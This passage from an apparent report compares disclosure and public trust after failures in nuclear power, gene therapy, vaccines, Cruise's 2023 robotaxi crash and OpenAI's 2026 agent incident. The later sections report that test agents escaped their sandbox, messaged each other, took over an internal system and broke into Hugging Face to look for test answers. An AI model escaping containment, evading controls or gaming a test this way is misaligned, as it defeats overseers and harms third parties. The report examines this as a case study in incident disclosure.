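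Knowing which companies share the fault does the most to limit unfair blame, but a single developer usually can't establish that. Irregular could have done so early, but it waited until all four developers had come forward. Until then, people couldn't tell which of the silent developers were not at fault.

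## Public trust after failures in nuclear power, vaccines and gene therapy

People who live near a nuclear plant, or whose children get vaccinated at school, have much less choice than a parent who loses faith in one toymaker and can buy from another, and they rely on a government to check the technology for them. The same is true of many people affected by AI, including those who have never bought an AI product. When such a technology fails, people may stop trusting the government as well as the company.

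Organisations in Japan's nuclear industry and in American gene therapy withheld information about failures, and the consequences were severe. Two vaccine scares gave opposite results on whether openness protects trust.

### Nuclear power in Japan

Monju was a prototype fast-breeder reactor, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. On 8 December 1995, a few months after it first supplied electricity, liquid sodium leaked from its cooling system and caught fire. No radioactivity escaped. The state-owned operator released a video of the damage with the worst scenes cut out, and within weeks it had to admit the cuts. In 1997 the operator gave a false account of a fire at another plant, and the government replaced it with a new body the next year. Monju didn't restart until 2010, but lawsuits and safety modifications also delayed it, so it is unclear how much the video contributed.

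The bigger scandal involved Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran 17 reactors. According to *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis*, an employee of a General Electric subsidiary who had inspected reactors with TEPCO's engineers told the government that TEPCO was falsifying its records. The government took two years to make this public. In 2002 its nuclear safety agency announced that TEPCO had tried to hide cracks in the steel shrouds around the cores of 13 reactors, and TEPCO admitted it the same day (Nuke Info Tokyo, an anti-nuclear group's newsletter). TEPCO's president apologised for 29 falsified reports, and the industry minister conceded that "two years is too long" (The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*).

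The cracks may not have been very dangerous. The safety agency saw no immediate threat, and TEPCO's own review judged 16 of the 29 cases "inappropriate" but none unsafe. However, TEPCO was not a neutral judge, and it no longer had all the evidence. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* reports that General Electric had to supply copies of some records because TEPCO's had been destroyed a year after the inspections. TEPCO later said its engineers avoided reporting problems to the government when they believed the plants were safe. Google's silence about its model's break-ins in 2026 rested on a similar judgement. Even if TEPCO's engineers were right about the cracks, the false records were an integrity failure.

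TEPCO had to shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection and warned of a possible power shortage in the summer of 2003. The governor of Fukushima, where ten of the reactors stood, withdrew his consent for a plan to use fuel containing plutonium.

Researchers happened to survey 142 people in the Tokyo area just before the TEPCO scandal broke, which makes their study unusually good evidence about opinion. They questioned the same people again in November 2002 and September 2003. Trust in TEPCO and in the nuclear power system had fallen by November, and a year after the scandal it had recovered only slightly. Because the same people answered each time, a change in who answered can't explain the drop. But the group was small and came from one region, and the researchers had no comparison group that hadn't heard the news.

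Japan's history may also explain the distrust. An uncontrolled chain reaction at a uranium plant in Tokaimura killed two workers in 1999, and Dawn's *Japan’s nuclear promise sours* blames the loss of trust on a decade of accidents and scandals. *Public Opinion on Nuclear Power in Japan after the Fukushima Disaster* (Earl, 2024) traces anti-nuclear feeling back to the atomic bombings of 1945 and to a US bomb test that contaminated Japanese fishermen in 1954. These events can't directly explain a fall that began after August 2002, but they may have made people react more strongly to TEPCO's admission. The same cover-up might have done less damage in a country without this history.

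### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died in a University of Pennsylvania experiment in September 1999, four days after doctors gave him a virus carrying a working gene. Steinbrook describes his death in *The Gelsinger Case* as the first directly attributed to gene transfer.

Gelsinger's death was public, but investigators found that the researchers had kept important facts from the volunteers. According to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*, the team hadn't told them that laboratory animals had died after higher doses. Gelsinger's liver was also working too poorly for him to have entered the trial. The lead investigator, James Wilson, owned stock in the company developing the therapy and stood to gain millions if it succeeded.

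The *Washington Post* then learned that researchers had asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and oversees medical research, to keep a death and two serious illnesses confidential, against the agency's policy. The newspaper filed a freedom of information request, and on 31 January 2000 it reported that gene therapy experiments had produced 691 serious adverse events, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger's Death?* recounts. Researchers had reported only 39 of them promptly to the NIH, less than 6%.

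The other 652 events may not have been deliberately concealed, or even caused by gene therapy. A serious adverse event can be any death or grave illness during a trial, whatever its cause, and many volunteers were already very ill. Some researchers may also have misunderstood which events they had to report. But California Healthline's *Reports Disclose 691 Deaths and Illnesses* notes that many of the late reports didn't explain the cause of death, so outsiders could not reliably tell harmless omissions from serious ones.

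The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended human research at Penn's gene therapy institute, and the university eventually closed the programme. Penn also paid the government $514,000, and Wilson accepted five years of restrictions on his human research. The FDA and NIH tightened their monitoring of trials everywhere, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. These decisions by regulators and a university don't show how far the public's trust fell, although Steinbrook writes that the case shook it.

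It is also unclear how much of the field's lost decade was due to Gelsinger's death and the missing reports. The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)* points to children in another trial who developed leukaemia in 2002 and 2003. Those cases would have slowed the field even if researchers had reported every event on time. Wilson said in Scientific American's *Tribulations of a Trial* that "stars were lining up" against gene therapy anyway. He has an obvious reason to think so, but the leukaemia cases partly support his view.

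### The faulty polio vaccine of 1955

On 12 April 1955, scientists announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. Within weeks, some of the children who had received it developed polio because one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had failed to kill the virus in some batches. The outbreak paralysed about 164 people and killed 10, according to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* reports that investigators reviewed 260 cases, 94 in vaccinated people and 166 in unvaccinated relatives or others in the community.

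The government dealt with the failure in public. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, and on 8 May the surgeon general halted all polio vaccination, according to Roos at History.com. Vaccine from other manufacturers began to return to use on 13 May. From the start of May, government epidemiologists sent regular reports to state health officers, while the surgeon general's office gave summaries to the press. A technical report on the vaccine followed in June and another on Cutter's product in August, according to CDC records. The government also introduced stricter safety checks.

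Officials had not been fully open. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had found live virus in some of Cutter's vaccine the year before, and her superiors didn't act on her warning. The government's reputation for candour in this case is therefore based on what it did after children fell ill.

In April, 84% of Americans told Gallup they planned to have their child vaccinated against polio, according to Marist Poll's *A Vaccine and a Vial*. That summer, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) interviewed 2,379 adults across the country. NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956) found that 17% of parents gave doubts or fears about the vaccine as a reason for not expecting their children to have it that year. Fear declined steadily between June and late August. Children aged 6 to 9 were the most likely to be offered the vaccine. The share of their parents who said their child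 had already had it, or who expected it that year, rose from 59% before 17 July to 72% afterwards. NORC warned that the later interviews included more people from big cities, which could account for part of the rise.

Parents were calm even though they had heard the news. Without prompting, about 44% of the public mentioned the possible danger or the need for more testing. But when interviewers asked who was responsible for the delay in supplying the vaccine, only 34% blamed anyone, including 9% who blamed the federal government and 6% who blamed Cutter. Some had only a vague idea of what had gone wrong, such as one person who thought Cutter had "made up a batch ahead of time and it fermented".

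Parents had a strong reason to accept the vaccine besides the government's openness, so openness may not fully explain this calm. In 1952 alone, polio had paralysed more than 21,000 Americans, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Women’s Work* (2025). The historian David Oshinsky says in PharmaLive's *Polio Vaccine Found Safe And Effective 60 Years Ago* that the incident barely reduced enthusiasm for the vaccine. He also thinks the gap between the public and the medical community was much smaller then than it is now. A more secretive government might also have kept most parents' trust, at least until somebody exposed its secrecy.

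The calm may not have lasted everywhere. *A Vaccination Scar*, a set of preliminary conference slides by Fairley, Jones and Rosé, compares places that had cases linked to Cutter with places that had none. Between 1968 and 1978, counties with such cases were 19 percentage points more likely to record a flu death among children under five. That could mean local families had become wary of vaccines. But few young children received flu vaccine in those years, and the same comparison found no clear difference in young children's deaths from measles, mumps and rubella, or from diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. The affected counties may have differed in other ways that explain the flu deaths.

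### The dengue vaccine in the Philippines

In April 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. A second dengue infection is often worse than the first. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine can act like a first infection, so the child's first real infection may be as dangerous as a second. Sanofi, the French company that makes the vaccine, announced in November 2017 that people who had never had dengue shouldn't receive it. By then more than 830,000 children had already been given it. The government halted the programme in December.

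Sanofi had announced the news itself, an approach supported by the experiments on stealing thunder, but confidence in all vaccines then collapsed. *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compared national surveys from 2015 and 2018, the second with 1,500 participants. The table gives the share who strongly agreed with each statement and, from the paper's chart, the share who agreed at all.

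| Statement | Strongly agreed, 2015 | Strongly agreed, 2018 | Agreed at all, 2015 | Agreed at all, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are important for children | 93% | 32% | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| Vaccines are safe | 82% | 21% | 97.3% | 65.2% |
| Vaccines are effective | 82% | 22% | 97.0% | 67.9% |

Most accounts quote only the first two columns, which make the collapse look more complete than it was. Strong agreement that vaccines are safe fell by 61 points, but total agreement fell by 32, so nearly half of the drop in strong agreement came from people moving to milder agreement. Strong agreement is also a demanding standard. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* estimates that only about 9% of people in Japan and France strongly agreed that vaccines were safe in 2015.

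Even on the milder measure, about a third of Filipinos no longer agreed that vaccines were safe. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* (2025) reports that vaccination rates plummeted, which contributed to outbreaks of measles and polio. Coverage was already dangerously low before the scare, according to Fortune, so the scare was not the only cause.

Sanofi's announcement wasn't the first warning, so the collapse may not have been a punishment for candour alone. In March 2016 two epidemiologists, Antonio and Leonila Dans, and other medical professionals had written to the health secretary, Janette Garin, that the vaccine might endanger some children. Garin followed the World Health Organization (WHO), which supported its use in children aged nine and over. When the Danses kept warning the public, she replied that doctors who spread "misinformation" would be responsible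 for preventable dengue deaths, according to Scientific American's *How the World’s First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster*. Dyer (2017), in *Philippines halts dengue immunisation campaign owing to safety risk*, adds that the campaign continued unchanged after the WHO itself warned in July 2016 of a possible threat to people who had never had dengue. So parents learned in 2017 both that the vaccine carried a risk and that their government had dismissed earlier warnings about it.

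Sanofi could also have found the risk sooner. Before vaccinating the children in its trials, it tested only 10 to 20% of them for earlier dengue infections, a practice it says is routine. Eva Harris, a dengue researcher, says she had told the company that its data couldn't show whether the vaccine put lives at risk. Sanofi later used a new blood test to work out which children had had dengue before vaccination, and announced the result. This looks more like a failure to detect the risk than concealment, but frightened parents had little reason to distinguish between the two.

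Politics made the backlash worse. President Benigno Aquino's government had bought the vaccine, and a rival's government was in office when the risk became public. Heidi Larson called Sanofi's announcement "a spark that fuelled the flames of underlying political ferment", according to LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*. Other countries just updated their guidelines and labels, which supports Larson's explanation, but the Philippines had also vaccinated hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren, so far more families there had reason to be afraid. Confidence in vaccines also fell over roughly the same period in Indonesia, which had no comparable dengue programme, so some of the Philippine decline may have had other causes.

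Parents also could do little in response to the news. Nobody can undo a vaccination, and a child who had never had dengue would remain at risk from the next infection. The danger from Cutter's vaccine, by contrast, passed within weeks for a child who stayed healthy. By September 2018, 154 vaccinated children had died of various illnesses, 19 of them of dengue. Most of the deaths had nothing to do with the vaccine, and even a dengue death might have happened without it, but a grieving family could hardly be sure.

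Sanofi still had good reason to disclose the risk, because otherwise the programme would have continued to vaccinate children whom the vaccine could harm. But the case suggests that disclosure cannot be relied on to protect trust when officials have already staked their credibility on the opposite claim.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to win

Kazuo Sato, a former head of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, told the Taipei Times (2003) that trust could be lost in "seconds" but was extremely hard to regain. The psychologist Paul Slovic had already proposed this as a general rule, the asymmetry principle. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) asked students how imaginary news stories about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news reduced trust more than good news increased it. One reason Slovic gave is that an accident is a definite event that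 people notice, whereas safety mostly consists of nothing happening. Another is that people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds.

Later experiments support the asymmetry but suggest that it depends on what people already believe. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. But many participants were already suspicious of the food, and people with firm views tended to interpret events to fit those views. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that reactions to news about nuclear power and food depended partly on how much people had trusted those industries beforehand.

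The Tokyo survey fits Slovic's claim best, since trust fell within three months and had barely recovered a year later. The gene therapy case can't test the claim without repeated measurements of public trust. The Cutter case fits it badly. According to the blog post *More complicated than I thought, part 3* (2021), fear of the vaccine faded over a single summer, and by January 1957 a Gallup survey found strong approval at every level of education. The charity that commissioned the survey still worried that too many people were unvaccinated, so approval didn't always lead to use. American parents seem to have had a lot of trust to begin with in 1955, and a working vaccine would prevent a disease they dreaded. Few companies can offer a comparable benefit after a failure.

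In the Philippines, trust recovered, but it took years. By 2024, 92% of people considered vaccines safe and 96% considered them important for children, compared with 98% and 99% in 2015, according to the Vaccine Confidence Project's *The Philippines*. These figures count everyone who agreed, so they are comparable to the last two columns of the table. Confidence had fallen again by up to 25 points during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to UNICEF's *New data indicates declining confidence in childhood vaccines* (2023). Slovic's claim that trust is hard to win doesn't mean that lost trust never returns.

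### How institutions and the media amplify a risk

Slovic's principle concerns how an individual reacts to news. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others proposed a theory of how news changes before it reaches people, which they called the social amplification of risk. Information about an event passes through scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, who can each make the danger seem larger or smaller by choosing what to pass on and how to describe it. People then act on the version that reaches them. Their actions can have further effects, such as lost sales or new laws, that spread to other companies and even other technologies.

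The Philippines is the clearest example. A warning about a dengue vaccine, which applied only to people who had never had dengue, led people to doubt vaccines against measles and polio. Politicians and the media helped spread the alarm, and some outlets reported falsehoods. In other countries, health authorities treated the same warning as a label change, and it had little wider effect.

The Japanese government kept the tip to itself for two years, then drew public attention to it with a press conference. The delay gave people a second reason to be angry. AI regulators could face the same problem if they receive confidential reports and say nothing, as the European Commission at first did with OpenAI's report about the wiki.

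Amplification does not necessarily mean that the public is overreacting. The *Washington Post* widened the story from one death to 691 adverse events by revealing a real failure to report them. The missing reports had made gene therapy look safer than anyone had grounds to believe.

The Cutter incident is again hard to explain. Newspapers covered it heavily, children had died, and the government stopped the whole programme, yet most parents still wanted the vaccine. Kasperson's theory is consistent with this because it allows institutions to calm people as well as alarm them, and the surgeon general's regular summaries may have calmed parents. But because the theory fits both panic and calm, a company can't use it to predict which to expect unless someone specifies beforehand which institutions will amplify the news and why.

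### Conditions that recur

Several conditions appear in more than one of the four histories. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Condition | Japanese nuclear power | Gene therapy | Polio vaccine | Dengue vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator implicated | Yes, it kept a tip private for two years | Partly, it had missed hundreds of events | Yes, it had licensed the vaccine despite a warning | Yes, officials had dismissed warnings |
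| Repeated revelations | Yes, over seven years | Yes, over several months | Few after the first weeks | Yes, over many months |
| Politicised setting | Somewhat | Little | Somewhat | Strongly |
| Involuntary risk | Yes, for people living nearby | No, but volunteers lacked important facts | Yes, for relatives and neighbours | Largely, as children received it through schools |
| Loss of trust | Lasted at least a year | Likely, but not measured | Small nationally | Large, with most of it regained by 2024 |

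Public trust survived the Cutter incident even though the US government was deeply involved and the health secretary and the director of the NIH both left their posts afterwards, so a regulator's involvement can't be enough to destroy trust. Involuntary risk can't be enough either, since most of the 260 people in the polio investigation hadn't received the vaccine. Repeated revelations better distinguish the other cases from Cutter. Each new disclosure undermines the previous reassurance. Politics may matter most when one party can blame another for the original decision, as in the Philippines.

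Four cases can't establish any of this. Suppose a coin toss determined whether each condition was present in each case, and the conditions had no effect on trust. A given condition would still match the pattern of outcomes perfectly one time in sixteen. Someone who tried twenty such conditions would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The table lists only four conditions, but historians can think of many more, and they choose among them already knowing how each case turned out.

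Well-known cases probably overstate how often a failure turns people against a technology. People remember Monju and Dengvaxia partly because trust collapsed afterwards. A company that disclosed a fault, fixed it and kept its customers is less likely to be remembered.

A single case is more informative if it affected some people more than others. *We are not Guinea Pigs* examines a drug trial that Pfizer ran on 200 children in a Muslim part of Nigeria during an epidemic in 1996. Eleven of the children died, and the deaths became public in 2000. Children born to Muslim mothers after the news received fewer routine vaccinations, and the drop was larger among educated mothers and those living where Muslims were a minority. The mothers didn't cut back on other kinds of health care. The distrust spread from a drug to vaccines, but it was concentrated among mothers who shared the victims' religion.

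## Two AI failures compared: Cruise in 2023 and OpenAI in 2026

Two AI failures have left unusually detailed records of what each company knew and whom it told. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and Cruise's staff briefed regulators without mentioning the dragging. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within two days of noticing something wrong. GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis fourteen months after the crash, while OpenAI paused some of its training and carried on. The details of the two cases support a narrower conclusion than that a cover-up is worse than the failure itself.

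### What Cruise's staff knew

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out who had known about the dragging and what they had told the authorities. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors for their report, which Cruise (2024) published.

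Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the dragging. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car alone, and executives spent much of the night trying to correct them. Just after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters saying that the Cruise car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team didn't yet know that this was wrong.

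At 3:45 a.m., an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had dragged the woman underneath it, and told colleagues in a chat channel with 77 members. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. A 45-second video of the dragging had been ready since 2:14, but the system didn't notify anyone until 6:28. Cruise took about six hours to detect the dragging, which is short by the standards of most AI incidents.

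The leaders considered correcting the company's public statement but decided that editing it would hurt their credibility. One employee described their mood as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". The "complete stop" line had been an honest mistake at midnight, but staff kept giving it to reporters well into the afternoon, even though the company knew by breakfast that it was false.

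On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked whether the car had dragged the woman. Cruise decided not to answer, and Forbes published the claim the next day, attributing it to a local politician. The article seems to have been the first public report of the dragging.

### What Cruise told the authorities

In four meetings with officials on 3 October, Cruise's staff followed the same plan, which was to play the full video and wait for questions. Before the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a company lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case the regulators asked about it, but nobody planned to bring it up.

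The engineer who presented the video was working from home, and his internet connection kept failing. The NHTSA officials didn't see the dragging and so didn't ask about it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, insists that Cruise never showed it that part of the video. Most of the Cruise staff who were there say Cruise played the whole video, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Some of the people giving the briefing hadn't known about the dragging either, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) describes them learning of it "on the fly" as they watched the video with officials.

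The connection worked throughout the last meeting, which was with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments. The officials immediately noticed that the car had moved again, asked to see the video several more times, and received direct answers. The table gives the disclosure lag for each audience.

| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | When Cruise first gave them the full video or account |
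|---|---|---|
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, with answers to questions | 3 October |
| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out, and no mention of the dragging | Video that afternoon, written account on 3 November |
| DMV | A video whose length is disputed, and no mention of the dragging | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
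| Reporters and the public | The "complete stop" line and a shortened video | 24 October |

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, the car's cameras had filmed it, and three city departments had seen the video by the end of the afternoon. The DMV eventually heard about it from another agency. It was almost certain to find out, so staying silent made no sense even if Cruise cared only about its own interests.

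The written reports to NHTSA went wrong in a different way. Federal rules required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who says he didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, and one of the lawyers who revised it knew about the dragging because he or she had attended the NHTSA briefing. The lawyers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" but didn't discuss adding the dragging. For the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the incident and the woman's condition. Someone replied that there was no news of her condition. He took this as an answer to both questions, and Cruise told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise included the dragging only in the third report, a month after the crash, and only because GM pressed for it.

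### Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators. The best argument for this is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it to the city, so hiding it from the DMV would have made little sense. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It was harsher about Cruise's dealings with the press, saying that critics who accused the company of misleading the media had a legitimate complaint.

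The finding on intent is narrower than it sounds. Two interviewees recalled hearing that a colleague had left the DMV meeting relieved that the officials hadn't noticed the dragging, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reasoned, fairly, that this relief doesn't prove anyone had planned to hide the dragging. But a person who realises that a regulator has missed something important and says nothing is concealing it from then on.

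The lawyers were also working for Cruise and GM, and they didn't interview any of the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on confusion and bad internet, although the law firm had said its findings might change as it reviewed more documents.

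A California Highway Patrol official told Cruise that he and his colleagues felt "punked", and someone from the DMV said Cruise had misled them. Much of what happened inside the company was a failure of competence, but the regulators couldn't see the internal confusion and acted on what looked like a failure of integrity.

### What the crash cost Cruise

On the morning after the crash, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss a larger fleet. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October, and on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then stopped its driverless service in every city and recalled 950 cars to change their software. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the chief executive and other senior executives resigned. In December the company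 cut 24% of its staff. By January 2024 the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The fines came later and were small. Cruise first offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000, then paid $112,500 in June 2024. It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million that September, and in November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. In December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after putting more than $10 billion into it since 2016.

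The three fines total about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02% of what GM had spent. In this case C, the loss from an exposed cover-up, consisted almost entirely of the lost permits and the time it would have taken to win them back. Merely raising the fine for a misleading report would have changed the calculation very little.

It is less clear how much of the loss was due to the concealment. The DMV suspended the permits partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe, and partly because the car had driven on with a person underneath it. Full disclosure on 3 October would have removed only the first reason. The DMV might still have suspended the permits, though it might have restored them sooner if it had trusted the company.

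GM said it left the robotaxi business because expanding in an increasingly competitive market would take too much time and money. It may have been playing down the loss of Cruise's permits. But robotaxis were already expensive before the crash, and GM might have given up on them anyway.

### Uber before Cruise, and Waymo after it

A company can lose its permission to operate without any cover-up, as Uber did in Arizona after an earlier crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A safety driver was supposed to take over in an emergency but had been looking at a phone. The police released video from the car within days, and the backlash wasn't about Uber hiding what the car had done. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December and sold its self-driving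 unit to Aurora, another developer, at the end of 2020.

Uber's programme lasted 33 months after its crash and Cruise's lasted 14, even though Uber's car killed someone and the woman in San Francisco survived. This is only weak evidence that misleading a regulator makes things worse, because the two businesses were different. Uber was running tests with a person at the wheel, whereas Cruise's business depended on carrying passengers without one, so a suspension would hurt Cruise far more.

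The two crashes may also have affected opinion differently. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. In a later AAA survey series, 68% were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024, a few months after Cruise's crash. So people seem to have held Uber's fatal accident against the technology and Cruise's cover-up mainly against Cruise.

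That fits the argument that a cover-up keeps the blame on one dishonest company. However, five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla driver was killed while using Autopilot, which could account for part of the rise in 2018. A death is also more frightening than an injury, whatever the company says afterwards.

In March 2024, while the Public Utilities Commission was still deciding how to punish Cruise, it allowed Cruise's main rival, Waymo, to expand its paid service to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 250,000 a week by April 2025. It still faced some hostility, and in February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to one of its cars. But regulators evidently judged the two companies separately, and former Cruise passengers could switch to Waymo.

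Americans have become a little less doubtful about AI drivers since 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who said AI drives worse than people had fallen by seven points. Cruise's conduct didn't stop that change, though it might have made it smaller.

### OpenAI's two days and the press's ten

On 8 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

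OpenAI's August technical report dates the discovery to 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the company. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July.

By OpenAI's account, it told Hugging Face two days after detecting the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, counted from the start of the break-in. Both figures are right, because OpenAI took eight days to detect the break-in and two more to investigate and tell people. Other starting points give longer delays. Slow detection, in that case by Anthropic, also caused most of the Philadelphia police's wait.

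| Starting point | Date | Days until OpenAI's public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Late May | About 56 |
| A security alert leads staff to the test, and they let it continue | 27 June | 24 |
| Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system | 5 July | 16 |
| The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 10 |
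| An alert starts the investigation | 19 July | 2 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 20 July | 1 |

The first three rows are the most damaging to OpenAI. On 27 June the staff on call traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test that later led to the break-in, and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, told the software's maker about the flaw and rebuilt the system. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents had internet access again the next day.

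In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published on the same day, uses "should have" instead of "could have", which comes closer to admitting fault. OpenAI explained that the team that saw the agents' messages in May was not the one handling the problem in July, and that the leaders in charge of the response didn't understand what the messages meant. It also said that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

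OpenAI couldn't have concealed the break-in before 11 July, because it hadn't happened yet. The early signals were evidence of a different problem, which was that agents were getting past controls inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had known about that for weeks without telling the public. The takeover discovered on 5 July would probably have counted as a control incident by itself under the federal definition published that October. No rule required OpenAI to announce it, and few companies would have. But if OpenAI had treated those events as incidents, it would have had a stronger reason to find out what its agents were doing before letting them start again.

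At both Cruise and OpenAI, some employees knew something that decision-makers either didn't know or didn't understand. This affected what regulators heard after the accident at Cruise and whether anyone prevented the accident at OpenAI. In this respect, the two cases are more alike than the contrast between an honest company and a dishonest one suggests.

OpenAI also deserves only moderate credit for its quick, candid statement, because Hugging Face already had evidence that pointed to OpenAI and the truth would probably have come out anyway.

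### How people reacted to OpenAI's disclosure

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and promised more detail once the investigation was complete. Headlines were blunter, such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Security specialists were less sure that the models were the main story. Cybersecurity veteran Jake Williams said that a model able to do all this "was not fully contained in a sandbox", which makes the incident OpenAI's failure rather than a feat of AI.

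Within three days, critics were complaining that OpenAI had said too little. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI also compared poorly with the victim, Hugging Face, which published a 23-page report on 28 July while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post, as Fortune (2026) noted. Those bullet points revealed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement, along with a separate investigation by the outside groups METR and Redwood Research.

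Disclosing the incident didn't end the pressure on OpenAI, but it shifted the criticism to how much the company had explained. Few critics accused it of lying. This put OpenAI in a much better position than Cruise was in three weeks after its crash.

Lawmakers also introduced bills within days. Legislators rarely write a bill from nothing that quickly, so the incident may have affected the timing of these bills more than their content. OpenAI asked for a stricter California law because the existing one didn't cover the incident. The company may have been sincere, but a firm that expects new rules also has an incentive to help shape them, and a stricter law would bind its competitors too.

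Whatever OpenAI's motive, its approach was more promising than Cruise's. At a meeting eleven days after the crash, Cruise's staff told NHTSA they were frustrated that it planned to investigate. In their notes for the meeting, they described such investigations as "punitive" and questioned the agency's motives.

OpenAI says it stopped all work on the model mainly responsible, paused part of the training of its next models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, "at significant cost". These steps were largely a consequence of the failure rather than the disclosure, and a responsible company would have taken them even if nobody outside had known. But disclosure would have made skipping them harder to justify, because the whole industry was watching.

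### What the polls show

If the incident turned the public against AI, polls taken before and after July 2026 should show it. The comparison works only if pollsters word the question the same way each time, because a small change in wording can shift the results by several points.

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released in March, found that 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. When Quinnipiac asked again in a second poll with the same title, released on 30 September, the figure was 53%. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% in both the March and September polls.

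| Poll | Answer | Earlier | Later | Was the July disclosure in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
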